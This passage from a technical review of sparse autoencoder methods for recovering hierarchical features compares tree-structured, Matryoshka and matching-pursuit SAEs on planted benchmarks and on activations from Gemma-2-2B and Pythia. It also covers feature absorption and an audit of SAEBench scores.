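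They saw the freedom of the atoms as an advantage, because "the dictionary elements will self-organize to match the prior". This is a drawback for anyone asking whether a network contains a hierarchy, since a dictionary trained to fit a tree can look hierarchical whatever the data contain. They compared 13 trees of different shapes on the patches with 90 percent missing pixels, and every one gave better reconstructions than a flat dictionary of the same size. These trees can't all match the true structure of natural images, so better reconstruction isn't evidence that the imposed tree is correct.

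Applying the penalty to an SAE would also weaken the guarantee that children fire only with their parents. SAE latents can't be negative, and Jenatton and colleagues warn that requiring nonnegative coefficients can zero a parent while its child stays active. In *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, Li and Ren add group sparsity to an SAE to reduce absorption. They divide the latents into five groups and make the penalty decay geometrically from group to group. This arranges the latents in levels, as in a Matryoshka SAE, but doesn't assign parents to individual latents.

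### Pursuit with a given tree

If the tree is known, matching pursuit can choose only among the roots at first and then among the children of atoms already in use. Signal-processing researchers used such greedy methods for wavelet trees well before Jenatton and colleagues proposed their algorithm for the convex penalty.

Under this restriction, the true dictionary has the lowest error however common the child is, which was not the case with ordinary pursuit in the constant-strength example. With $a$ in the parent slot and $u$ in the child slot, the encoder must first pick $a$ for the joint input, with coefficient 1.5. It then picks $u$ with coefficient 1.06, which puts back part of the parent direction that the first step removed. These two steps leave a quarter of the input's squared length as error, while the true atoms leave none. If the joint atom is in the parent slot instead, it reconstructs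 the joint input in one step, but two steps on a lone parent again leave a quarter of the squared length.

The advantage depends on stopping early. With more steps and negative updates, the encoder would keep correcting the parent's coefficient until it reached zero, producing the absorbed code. Each atom should therefore be used at most once per input. The experimenter also has to supply the tree, so the method can test whether features are learnable under the right hierarchy but cannot discover that hierarchy.

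### Architectures with built-in trees

Recent SAEs build parent–child links into the network and learn at least part of the tree. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) introduced the first in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. *From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) and *Tree SAE* followed.

| Architecture | Constraint | What is fixed and what is learned | Planted test |
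|---|---|---|---|
| Muchane and colleagues | A small SAE under each parent latent runs only when the parent is active | Two levels and the number of children fixed; their content learned | None reported |
| Luo and colleagues | Each feature has at most one parent | Number of levels fixed; links learned together with the features | A later 24-feature graph |
| *Tree SAE* | A latent fires only if its assigned parent fires | Size of each level fixed; links revised during training | The same 24-feature graph |

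In Muchane and colleagues' design, a TopK encoder first selects the active parents. Each active parent then passes the input to its own small SAE, which works in a four- or eight-dimensional space and keeps one of 16 or 64 children. The design adds the child's contribution to the parent's, following the increment convention.

Keeping only one child per active parent suits generators with mutually exclusive siblings, but would fail on trees whose siblings can fire together. *Digging Deeper* (2026) instead lets several children fire under each active parent. A two-level dictionary would also be too shallow for SynthSAEBench-16k, whose trees have four levels.

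The gate keeps a parent latent active whenever its child fires, but it does not control how strongly the parent fires. A parent latent could satisfy the gate with an activation of 0.01 while its child's atom supplied nearly all of the parent direction, and the final reconstruction would still be perfect. Muchane and colleagues discourage this by adding a second reconstruction term, with a weight of 0.1, that uses only the parents. This term has the same role as the inner loss of a Matryoshka SAE, so it should also cause a little hedging.

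The gate also can't stop another top-level latent from learning the joint direction. But this wouldn't save any of the TopK budget, which counts only parents and not their children. A planted test could easily check whether such duplicates appear anyway.

*Tree SAE* applies the gate over two or four levels, so a latent fires only if all its ancestors do. The loss is nested as in a Matryoshka SAE, with one prefix for each level. This again stops a parent from firing only weakly while its child reconstructs the input.

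A child latent receives no training when its parent is inactive, so assigning children to the wrong parents wastes latents. The training procedure therefore periodically reassigns dead children. It gives each parent a capacity $C_p$, the total loss on the inputs where the parent fires, and distributes the children to maximise the smallest $C_p / k_p$, where $k_p$ is the parent's number of children. For example, if two parents have capacities of 12 and 5 and there are four children to assign, the first parent gets three and the second gets one. On GPT-2 small, an open language model, about 8 percent of the third level's latents were dead without this procedure and almost none were dead with it.

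The procedure learns the tree only in a limited sense. It moves only dead latents, and it picks their new parents by the amount of error rather than by similarity of meaning. A live child stays in place and adapts to the inputs its parent lets through. If a parent has more planted children than slots, a latent under an unrelated parent could learn one of the extra children, but it would fire only when both parents were active.

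### When child-implies-parent is not enough

In a gated SAE, a child latent can fire only when its parent does, so joint firing cannot show that the link between them means anything. *Tree SAE* argues more broadly against using joint firing, which it calls activation coverage, as the criterion for a parent-child link. In one of its two counterexamples, a latent with no clear meaning fires on about 20 percent of tokens. Many specific latents fire only when it does, so it looks like the parent of unrelated concepts. In the other, a latent for expressions of time such as "today" looks like the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it fires weakly on those words.

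The proposed remedy adds a condition on directions. For each child, a linear probe learns to separate the inputs where the child latent fires from all others. If $d_c^*$ is the probe's direction, the reconstruction score is

$$S = \min\big(w_c^\top d_c^*,\; w_p^\top d_c^*\big)$$

where $w_c$ and $w_p$ are the child's and parent's atoms. Both atoms must point toward the child concept for the score to be high. In the example, the political latent scores much lower as a child of the time latent than two genuine subtypes do.

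The first part of the argument is convincing because the counterexamples require only ordinary dense or noisy latents. The new condition is harder to apply to a planted tree. If the parent $a$ and child increment $b$ are perpendicular, a probe needs only $b$ to detect whether the child fired. An ideal probe would point along $b$ and have no component along $a$, so the true parent would score zero.

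A cruder probe, the difference between average inputs with and without the child, can give a different answer. At the rates of the four-feature model, it gives a direction near $0.79a + b$, and the true pair then scores 0.62. Under the other convention, where the child's vector contains the parent, one would expect a high score. A planted test of the criterion must therefore fix both the convention and the probe before counting a low score as a false link. This ambiguity is an example of what Grandien and colleagues observe, that researchers have not agreed on what a meaningful feature hierarchy should satisfy.

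*Tree SAE* also gives a proof that its loss leads to high reconstruction scores, under simplifying assumptions that include a single direction for the child concept. The proof allows one other outcome, in which the parent latent learns the child concept and the child latent contributes nothing. This would also satisfy the gate, but the parent would lose its general meaning.

### When the imposed structure is wrong

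An imposed tree can omit one of a child's parents or link the child to an unrelated feature, and the second error does much more damage. Suppose a child fires only when both of its parents do. If the learner links it to just one of them, a gate based on that link never blocks the child. If the learner instead links it to an unrelated feature that fires independently on 25 percent of inputs, the gate blocks three quarters of the child's firings.

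The closest existing test concerns the first problem. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) planted a graph of 24 features, eight with no parent, eight with one and eight with two. A child could fire only when all of its parents did. They counted how many features each method found and how many complete parent sets it got right. They also offered 32 false parent sets, such as grandparents, merely correlated features, and one parent out of a true pair.

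| Method | Features found, of 24 | Correct sets with 0, 1 and 2 parents, of 8 each | False sets rejected, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat SAE | 24 | 8, 0, 0 (by default) | – |
| Matryoshka SAE | 19 | 8, 0, 0 (by default) | – |
| *Tree SAE* | 10 | 6, 2, 0 | 28 |
| Luo and colleagues | 23 | 8, 2, 0 | 25 |
| Adaptive Graph SAE (Shen and colleagues) | 24 | 8, 8, 8 | 32 |

The single-parent methods were bound to score zero on features with two parents, but each could have represented all eight links to single parents and found only two. The flat SAE found every feature without a hierarchy, so the features in this graph were not hard to find. *Tree SAE* lost more than half of them, while the forest of Luo and colleagues lost just one. Imposing a tree on data that do not form one can therefore coincide with serious damage to the dictionary, but does not always do so.

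These scores do not show that the second parents caused the damage. Running the same methods on 24 features arranged in a proper tree would separate the effect of the wrong structure from general training difficulties. Shuffling the parents in a given tree while keeping the number of children fixed would test the more harmful kind of error. Shen and colleagues report neither comparison for the toy graph.

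Their own method, the Adaptive Graph SAE, alternates between inferring the graph and retraining the dictionary. It compares whole sets of parents against smaller sets and alternatives. A set must be active on most of the child's firings, and the child must improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents provide. The parents' combined contribution must also resemble the child's:

$$S_{\text{rep}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big\|z_c w_c - \sum_{p} z_p w_p\big\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|z_c w_c\|^2}$$

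Both averages run over the inputs where the child fires. If the parent and child increment are perpendicular and equally strong, the numerator is 2 and the denominator is 1, so the score is −1. Rescaling the parent's contribution to best fit the child would raise the score only to zero, so the method would still reject the true link at any positive threshold. Its perfect result presumably depends on planted children overlapping their parents in direction, and may not carry over to the perpendicular trees of the other toy experiments.

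## Comparing the methods on one large planted hierarchy

On the 20-feature tree, MP-SAE beat both the Matryoshka SAE and the flat SAEs. But on SynthSAEBench-16k, the Matryoshka SAE matches the planted features best, while MP-SAE reconstructs best but learns poor features. In two studies on independent features, with no trees, the Matryoshka SAE does worse than plain TopK. Differences in the data, the dictionary width and the score explain much of the disagreement between these rankings, but not all of it.

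### Holding the comparison equal

An SAE that uses more latents per input can reconstruct better whatever its design, so the methods need the same L0. BatchTopK and MP-SAE take the L0 as a setting. L1 and JumpReLU SAEs have a penalty weight instead, and nobody can tell in advance which L0 a given weight will produce. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore use a controller that adjusts the weight during training. After each batch it updates a running average of the L0, $\bar\ell$. If this is above the target $\ell^*$, it multiplies the weight by $1 + \Delta$, and if below, by $1 - \Delta$, where

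$$\Delta = 0.0003\, g \tanh\left(10\, \frac{|\bar\ell - \ell^*|}{\ell^*}\right)$$

The tanh limits the size of each step. The factor $g$ is normally 1, but drops to 0.01 when the L0 is already moving towards the target, to prevent overshooting. For an SAE stuck at twice its target, the penalty would double about every 2,300 batches in a run of about 195,000.

The right L0 to aim for is less obvious. An average input in the benchmark has 34 active features, but a perfect dictionary of the 4,096 most frequent features would have an L0 below 34, because the other 12,288 features account for some of those active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore train at a range of L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds at each.

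Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train each SAE with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples, which takes 15 to 20 minutes on one high-end GPU. All seeds use the same planted dictionary, so the results don't show whether another draw of directions would change the ranking. They also tuned some designs more than others. They adjusted JumpReLU's settings for synthetic data and gave the Matryoshka SAE its own auxiliary loss, but used a simplified MP-SAE that always takes a fixed number of steps.

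### Results on SynthSAEBench-16k

The Matryoshka SAE had the highest MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction, with F1 peaking at about 0.88. MP-SAE had the highest explained variance but poor MCC and F1. JumpReLU and BatchTopK had similar scores, with nearly identical F1 at L0 values of 20 and 25. For most SAEs, the five seeds gave almost the same scores.

The Matryoshka SAE did worse at the lowest L0 values, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute to its dead latents. BatchTopK also had more dead latents at an L0 of 15. MP-SAE had no dead latents at any setting, and neither did the L1 SAE as long as its penalty rose gradually at the start of training.

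Raising the L0 improved recall and reduced precision in every design. Some of this tradeoff is unavoidable, since a latent that fires more often will detect its feature more often but also produce more false positives. But no design came close at any L0 to the supervised probes' F1 score of 0.974 (precision 0.980, recall 0.968).

The comparison slightly favours the probes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose each probe's threshold to maximise its F1, whereas an SAE latent counts as firing whenever it is above zero. The probe average also covers a fixed list of features, while the SAE average covers whichever features the latents match. But a probe is a weighted sum with a threshold, the same form as a latent's encoder. An encoder of this kind can therefore detect the features even with this much superposition, so the SAEs' lower scores must come mostly from the solutions that training finds.

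### Absorption is not measured separately

The benchmark's scores combine absorption with every other kind of error, so a low F1 could come from absorption, hedging, a badly placed threshold or a latent that matches no particular feature. Absorption could affect a large share of the latents, because 2,688 of the 4,096 most frequent features are parents. The Matryoshka SAE's lead is consistent with reduced absorption, since absorbing a common child lowers MCC far more than the mild hedging that replaces it. The benchmark's labels make it possible to test this by measuring how often each parent latent fires when each child is present.

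The generator may also make the parents hard to identify, because correcting the children's rates leaves few inputs where a parent fires alone. If four exclusive children each have a target rate of 40 percent of their parent's, the correction gives each a sampling probability of $0.4 \times 2.2 = 0.88$ when the parent fires. All four then stay silent with probability $0.12^4$, or about once in 5,000 of the parent's firings. (The copula's correlations would change this figure somewhat.)

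### What the ablations change

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the generator, mostly testing SAEs at an L0 of 25. Across these variants, the Matryoshka SAE generally kept the best MCC and F1, and MP-SAE the best reconstruction.

One variant used deeper trees, with two children per node down to a depth of six. It also put 16,256 of the 16,384 features into trees, up from 10,880, so depth was not the only change. The ranking of the methods stayed the same, and the L1 SAE did poorly on every measure. The ranking also stayed the same in another variant, which made all the features rarer.

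Stronger correlations between features raised explained variance in every design except the Matryoshka SAE, where dead latents seem to have interfered. F1 fell slightly. This pattern would be expected if the SAEs mix correlated features, but the correlations tested were weaker than the settings imply, because the generator rescales its correlation factors whenever they grow too large for a valid matrix. With 25 factors and 16,384 features, rescaling begins at a scale of about 0.12, so raising the scale further, to the maximum of 0.25, should have no effect. The typical correlation never gets much above 0.08, compared with 0.05 in the standard benchmark.

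As the standard deviation of each feature's firing strength rose from 0.5 to 10, MCC improved and F1 fell for every SAE. At high values, the L1 SAE had the best MCC. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that occasional very strong firings make a feature's direction easier to learn, while weak firings are hard to detect because features overlap. They have no explanation for the L1 SAE's high MCC.

Part of the effect may come from the hierarchy. The generator replaces negative strengths with zero, and a parent at zero sets its children to zero. With a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 10, about a third of a feature's firings would get a strength of zero. A leaf three levels below its root needs four positive draws, which happens about a fifth of the time, so this variant makes lower-level features much rarer as well as more variable.

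None of the variants removes the trees or changes the number of latents. The ablations show that the ranking is robust within this family of data, but they can't show how much of the ranking is due to the hierarchy.

### Why matching pursuit loses its lead

At each step, MP-SAE can reduce the error by choosing an atom whose feature is absent, if that atom happens to point roughly along the residual. Such atoms are easier to find in fewer dimensions. If the residual points in a random direction, the best of 4,096 random atoms removes about 0.9 percent of the residual's squared length in 1,536 dimensions, 1.7 percent in 768 and 5 percent in 256. A single-pass encoder has much less opportunity to reduce the error this way, because it sets all its activations from the original input.

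Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the effect of superposition by varying the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536 while keeping the features the same. With fewer dimensions, and so more superposition, explained variance fell for the other SAEs but rose for MP-SAE, even though MP-SAE's MCC and F1 got worse. They conclude that MP-SAE overfits the overlap between directions. The directions in the 20-feature tree were perpendicular, so there was no overlap to overfit.

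Choi and colleagues provide a check without trees, since their planted features fire independently. They gave each SAE one latent per feature and varied the number of features and how unevenly they fire. In the uneven settings, a feature's firing rate falls with its rank raised to the power shown, so a higher exponent means a longer tail of rare features. The table gives the MCC in six of their 16 settings. ConSDL, in the last row, is their method without an encoder.

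| Method | 4 per dimension, even | 8, even | 8, exponent 0.5 | 8, exponent 0.7 | 16, even | 16, exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| TopK | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| BatchTopK | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Matryoshka | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| MP-SAE | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
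| ConSDL | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

With 16 features per dimension and even rates, MP-SAE behaved as it does on SynthSAEBench. It explained 57 percent of the variance, more than any other SAE, but its MCC was close to that of random atoms. With 8 features per dimension, it recovered the features almost perfectly, even though the typical cosine between nearest neighbours is about 0.14 to 0.15 in all these settings. Overlap alone therefore doesn't prevent recovery, and the number of candidate features for each input seems to matter more.

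Uneven firing rates cause another kind of failure. At 8 features per dimension, raising the firing-rate exponent from 0.5 to 0.7 cut MP-SAE's MCC from 0.94 to 0.25 and its explained variance from 91 to 19 percent. Overfitting can't explain this, because reconstruction got worse too. SynthSAEBench uses an exponent of 0.5 and has 21 features per dimension, so it falls on the crowded side of the table.

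Other differences from the 20-feature test may also hurt MP-SAE's performance, though nobody has varied them one at a time. In that test, MP-SAE had a latent for every feature and stopped once the residual was small. On SynthSAEBench, it has one latent for every four features and takes the same number of steps on every input, even when fewer features are active. The benchmark also scales each child's strength with its parent's, which weakens the advantage of separate atoms.

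### Why the Matryoshka SAE loses elsewhere

When the 3,200 independent features of Korznikov and colleagues all fired equally often, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, while the Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs failed. Every design had the right width and target L0. Matryoshka's nested loss can't be the main cause, since the two flat designs failed just as badly. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's fixed limit on active latents for every input leaves training less room to find other ways of representing the data.

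When feature frequencies ranged from about three in a million to 6 percent, the Matryoshka SAE again recovered far fewer features than TopK. It found slightly more mid-frequency features than the flat designs but missed some of the most frequent ones.

Choi and colleagues' results isolate the effect of nesting better, because flat SAEs work in some of their settings. The Matryoshka SAE scored below TopK in all 16 settings and never above BatchTopK. At 8 features per dimension, it scored 0.41 below BatchTopK when all features were equally common, but only 0.10 below when the rates were most uneven, at an exponent of 1.0. A likely reason is that when features are equally common and independent, none of them belongs in the first group of latents more than any other, yet that group must still reconstruct every input alone. With uneven rates, the SAE at least has a sensible order to learn.

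It would be natural to conclude that the Matryoshka SAE wins when the data contain trees and loses when they don't. But Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four designs on SynthSAEBench, and the Matryoshka SAE came last again:

| Design | Explained variance, L0 20 | Mean best cosine, L0 20 | Explained variance, L0 100 | Mean best cosine, L0 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
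| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

TopK's first place doesn't contradict Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who didn't test plain TopK. The two studies' results conflict on the other three designs, which both studies trained.

Dictionary width is probably part of the answer. In their other experiment, Korznikov and colleagues score each planted feature by its best cosine with any atom. If they averaged this score over all 16,384 features here too, they must have used a much wider dictionary than the benchmark recommends. A dictionary of 4,096 atoms could not reach 0.825, because the features are so close to perpendicular that its best possible average is about 0.6, with each atom shared among four features.

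The choice of score also affects the ranking. A dictionary containing just the 128 roots has a perfect MCC, but would score about 0.1 when averaged over all the planted features. A method that learns general features cleanly does well on MCC, while the average over all features depends mostly on rare leaves. The Matryoshka SAE could well be better at learning frequent parents and worse at learning rare leaves, in which case both rankings would be right.

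Something else must differ too, because at an L0 of 20, JumpReLU scored 0.441 and BatchTopK 0.322 in the rerun, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the two almost equal. Korznikov and colleagues don't give the training length or the Matryoshka group sizes for these runs. Training both sets of SAEs at the same width and scoring them both ways would show how much of the disagreement remains.

The two studies of independent features also got different results for TopK. It succeeded in Korznikov and colleagues' study with 32 features per dimension, but failed in Choi and colleagues' study with 12 and 16. One possible reason is that some of Choi and colleagues' SAEs had not finished learning. They were trained for five passes over a million inputs, compared with 200 million samples on SynthSAEBench.

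### Replacing the encoder with sparse coding

In place of an encoder, ConSDL, published in October 2026, searches on each input $x$ for the nonnegative coefficients that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Wz - b\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where $W$ is the dictionary, $b$ a constant offset and $z$ the vector of coefficients. Because the L1 penalty makes the coefficients too small, ConSDL refits the nonzero ones without it before each dictionary update.

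ConSDL's MCC was between 0.92 and 1.00 in all 16 settings, including those where every SAE failed. A million inputs therefore contain enough information to recover 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, so the SAEs did not fail for lack of data. When the rates were most uneven, ConSDL's codes were less accurate than its directions and used 103 to 128 atoms per input, about twice the planted number.

The search is slow. With 12,288 latents on activations from Pythia-160m, training took about ten times as long per input as for TopK, and encoding new inputs took about 22 times as long. Comparing the methods on the same number of samples therefore favours ConSDL, and a comparison at equal computing time would be closer.

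These data contain no trees, and the method may not succeed on data that do, since the two-feature theorem predicts absorption when the coefficients are ideal. Refitting wouldn't undo this, because it changes only the sizes of the coefficients already chosen. ConSDL's penalty on similar atoms that fire together wouldn't help much either. In complete absorption, the parent atom and the merged atom never fire together, so the penalty doesn't apply. It would apply only in partial absorption, when a strong parent makes both fire. By this reasoning, ConSDL should recover the features outside the trees very well and still absorb many parents. SynthSAEBench-16k would be a good test of this prediction.

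### What a ranking depends on

In their survey of superposition, Shi and colleagues note that theoretical limits on recovery often seem to conflict because they assume different decoders, feature strengths or error tolerances. Experimental rankings seem to conflict for the same reasons, and also because experiments differ in dictionary width, firing rates and training length. Even on synthetic data, the best SAE for recovering features depends on the setup, and a benchmark with one fixed generator can identify the best SAE only for that generator.

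A comparison meant to say something about hierarchy should therefore repeat the ranking on a few variants, changing one thing at a time:

| Variant | What it would help to explain |
|---|---|
| No trees, with every feature kept at the rate measured in the original data | Whether the hierarchy causes the errors, or rarity and crowding do |
| Rarer children, so that parents often fire alone | Whether methods miss parents that the data clearly show to be separate features |
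| Even and uneven firing rates | Whether nested training benefits from the trees or just from an order of frequency |
| 4, 8 and 21 features per dimension | Whether good reconstruction comes from the features or from overlap |
| Child strengths independent of the parent's | How much the scaling of strengths encourages merged atoms |
| One latent per feature, as well as one for every four | Whether the mixing is absorption or hedging |

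The first variant is the most important, because no published ablation of SynthSAEBench includes it. Every variant needs to include plain TopK, because it did so well for Korznikov and colleagues. Absorption also needs to be measured separately for each parent. Running five methods with five seeds on all six variants takes 150 runs at a single L0. At the benchmark's usual 15 to 20 minutes per run, that is about two days on one GPU, plus extra time for the wider dictionaries.

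## Testing the toy results on language-model activations

Flat SAEs absorb parent features in language models much as they do on planted trees, and Matryoshka SAEs reduce this absorption in both settings. Matching pursuit, however, recovered the small planted tree best but absorbed more than the other designs on Gemma-2-2B. All these comparisons rely on proxy scores, and a 2026 audit found that two popular ones measure feature recovery poorly.

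### Absorption in the first-letter task

Spelling supplies a hierarchy with free labels, since every occurrence of "short" is also an occurrence of a word that starts with S. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They took the activation at the new word's token and trained a linear probe for each letter. Their absorption rate then takes four steps:

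1. Find the letter's main latents. A simple classifier uses the best latent, then the best two, and so on. Each extra latent that raises F1 by more than 0.03 counts as a main latent, which allows for harmless splits such as capital and lowercase L.
2. Collect the tokens where the probe recognises the letter but all the main latents are silent.
3. For each of these tokens, estimate how far the model's preference for the correct letter over the others would fall if one set each latent to zero.
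4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.

The rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

The third step checks that the model uses the absorbed direction. On the token "short", the latent for that word has a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly as the main latent usually does, so it adds a similar amount of the first-letter direction. Setting it to zero had an effect above 6, while every other latent's effect was well below 0.5. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from this latent's atom before setting the latent to zero. The child's atom therefore contains the parent's direction, and the model uses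 that direction on this token, as the toy model would predict.

The proportions differ from those in most planted trees, though. If the probe's direction is the parent and the rest of the atom is the child, a cosine of 0.12 means the child is about eight times as strong as the parent. Under an L1 penalty, this ratio strengthens the incentive to merge. Merging reduces the penalty by 59 percent of the parent's share when the two strengths are equal, and by 94 percent of it when the ratio is eight to one. Generators that give parents and children similar strengths may therefore understate the incentive for absorption in a real model.

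Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. These included Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, at widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, as well as L1 and TopK SAEs that they trained on two other small models. The absorption rate varied widely between letters. It rose with width and fell as L0 increased, and the toy model accounts for both trends. A wider SAE has latents for more child features, and a tighter limit on active latents increases the pressure to fire the child without the parent.

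The metric works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention then moves the information about the letter to the end of the prompt, and changes at the original token no longer affect the output. It also misses cases where several children absorb the parent together or where the parent latent fires weakly. In the toy model with varying strengths, the parent latent usually fired at about a fifth of the correct value, so this metric would have counted no absorption. Chanin and colleagues describe a variant that measures how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes. It would work at every layer and could count weak firing, but they preferred the stricter version for establishing that absorption exists.

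### Matryoshka SAEs on TinyStories and Gemma

Bussmann and colleagues first studied a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. In a flat SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "girl" and female names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily" and "Sue", which now had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had specific latents for these names, but its general latent for female words still fired on them. This is a single hand-picked example, but it shows the same failure and fix as the toy tree.

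The Gemma-2-2B experiment is more systematic. Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents and five nested prefixes on 500 million tokens, and compared them with six flat designs trained on the same data in the same order. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
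| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Reconstruction gets slightly worse when absorption falls, as one would expect. At higher L0 values, when Bussmann and colleagues fed the reconstructions back into Gemma, the model predicted text about as well as with reconstructions from flat SAEs.

The Matryoshka atoms also had less in common with one another. Bussmann and colleagues trained small SAEs on the atoms themselves, and these explained 55 percent of the variance among BatchTopK atoms and 42 percent among Matryoshka atoms. The difference could arise because child atoms no longer contain their parent's direction, or because fewer atoms combine unrelated features.

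The probing results are more mixed. Across 35 classification tasks, the best single latent from a Matryoshka SAE beat the best one from BatchTopK at every L0, but Matryoshka beat all the other designs only at low L0. Its latents were about as easy for another language model to describe as BatchTopK's. So the large drop in absorption did not bring an equally large gain in general usefulness, at least on these tasks.

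Bussmann and colleagues also tested networks trained on chess and Othello, the one setting where a reasonably full list of a trained network's features is available. Here Matryoshka SAEs did not have the clear advantage they showed on spelling. They matched the other designs up to an L0 of about 150 and did slightly worse above it. Bussmann and colleagues point out that the chess network has only 512 dimensions, so an L0 of 150 is large for its size. Another possible explanation is that few parent features in the list of board properties have children common enough to absorb them.

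The Gemma comparison also does not show whether nesting causes hedging, since the first-letter metric detects only parent latents that fail to fire. The separate tests on language models found hedging mainly in narrow SAEs, and the inner prefixes of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow.

### Matching pursuit absorbs more on Gemma

Results on the small planted tree suggested that an encoder working in steps could separate parent features from their children. Chanin (2025) tested this on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*. He trained MP-SAEs with about 32,000 latents on 300 million tokens, at L0 values of about 85 and 265, and compared them with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at the same L0.

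The MP-SAEs reconstructed best and the Matryoshka SAEs worst. Every MP-SAE did worse than the other designs on probing with one latent or with 16, across more than 100 datasets. Chanin had hoped that MP-SAEs would reduce absorption, but they showed much more of it than BatchTopK SAEs, and Matryoshka SAEs showed the least. He suggests that absorption is one way to improve reconstruction at a given L0, and that a more flexible encoder makes more use of it. This fits the earlier calculation, in which matching pursuit picks a merged atom first because it has the largest projection on the input.

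Chanin doesn't consider the analysis rigorous, and each setting had one training run. An MP-SAE took about a day to train, compared with about two hours for a flat SAE, so repeating the MP-SAE runs would be slow. The implementation may also have affected the results, because it did not hold the atoms at length 1, and they became shorter in the runs with lower L0. Each step then subtracted less than the full projection, so the algorithm differed slightly from the one in the planted test.

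Still, the pattern matches the SynthSAEBench results rather than those from the 20-feature tree, which, unlike Gemma, has perpendicular directions and a full set of latents. A method that can separate a parent from its child in a small planted test may not do so when many other features compete for the same latents.

### Collapse to the parent on Pythia

Zhang and colleagues tested their predicted threshold for collapse on public TopK SAEs for Pythia-160m. They took families of nouns from WordNet, such as the parent "fruit" with the children "apple", "banana" and "pear", and estimated a threshold for each family from the model's activations. A family with a higher threshold should be less likely to collapse. Because they did not know how many children were active, they used the family's size instead.

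For each family, they found the latent that fired strongest on the largest share of the family's words. Before measuring anything, they registered the prediction that this share would fall as the threshold rose, with a correlation of −0.6 or lower. Across 50 families, the correlation was +0.41. When they repeated the test on the larger Pythia-410m, it was +0.49.

Zhang and colleagues traced the wrong sign to family size. A single latent takes a larger share of a small family by chance alone, and the formula also sets a higher threshold for small families. But correcting for chance only brought the correlation to about zero, so the predicted relationship still did not appear. The measure also changed with the SAE's width, which the theory does not predict, and they accept that this points to a real failure of the toy results to transfer.

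They then developed a measure based on the dictionary's atoms instead of its firings. It takes how well the atoms match the family's shared direction and subtracts how well they match the individual children on average. They chose the details on one set of families, froze them, and tested unseen families:

| Layer | Correlation, families used to choose the measure | Correlation, unseen families |
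|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.681 | −0.605 (75 families) |
| 11 | −0.933 | −0.914 (41 families) |

These correlations did not appear in groups with randomly substituted children. The result on unseen families is good evidence of a regularity, and reporting the failed test in full makes it more credible.

This experiment is weaker evidence for the theorem because the SAEs all had the same limit of 32 active latents, so nothing moved a family across its threshold. It shows that families with a higher estimated threshold tend to have a smaller parent advantage. The measure also defines the parent direction differently at the two layers, and the parent advantage could grow even if the dictionary lost no children.

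Zhang and colleagues rule out hedging because the encoder and decoder directions of the relevant latents have a median cosine of 0.94. The toy experiments do not support this inference, because hedging changes the encoder and decoder in the same way in those experiments. A high cosine is stronger evidence against strong absorption in the usual sense than against hedging.

### An audit of the scores

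Most comparisons on language models use a shared set of tests. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues) provides eight evaluations and results for more than 200 SAEs. Three of the evaluations matter most here. Sparse probing measures how well a few latents can classify a concept. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most important for one class and checks whether this damages the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for other classes. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) trains a deliberately biased classifier, for example one that confuses profession with gender, and measures how much removing the latents for the unwanted concept reduces the bias.

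*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* recreates these three tests on SynthSAEBench. It uses 35 SAEs, covering five designs at seven L0 values, and compares their rank on each test with their rank on MCC and F1. A good score should have a high positive correlation with at least one of the two:

| Test | Setting | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 latent | +0.70 | +0.31 |
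| Sparse probing, single features | 16 latents | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 16 latents | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP | 10 latents removed (standard) | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 latents removed | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 latents removed (standard) | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | 500 latents removed | −0.64 | −0.42 |

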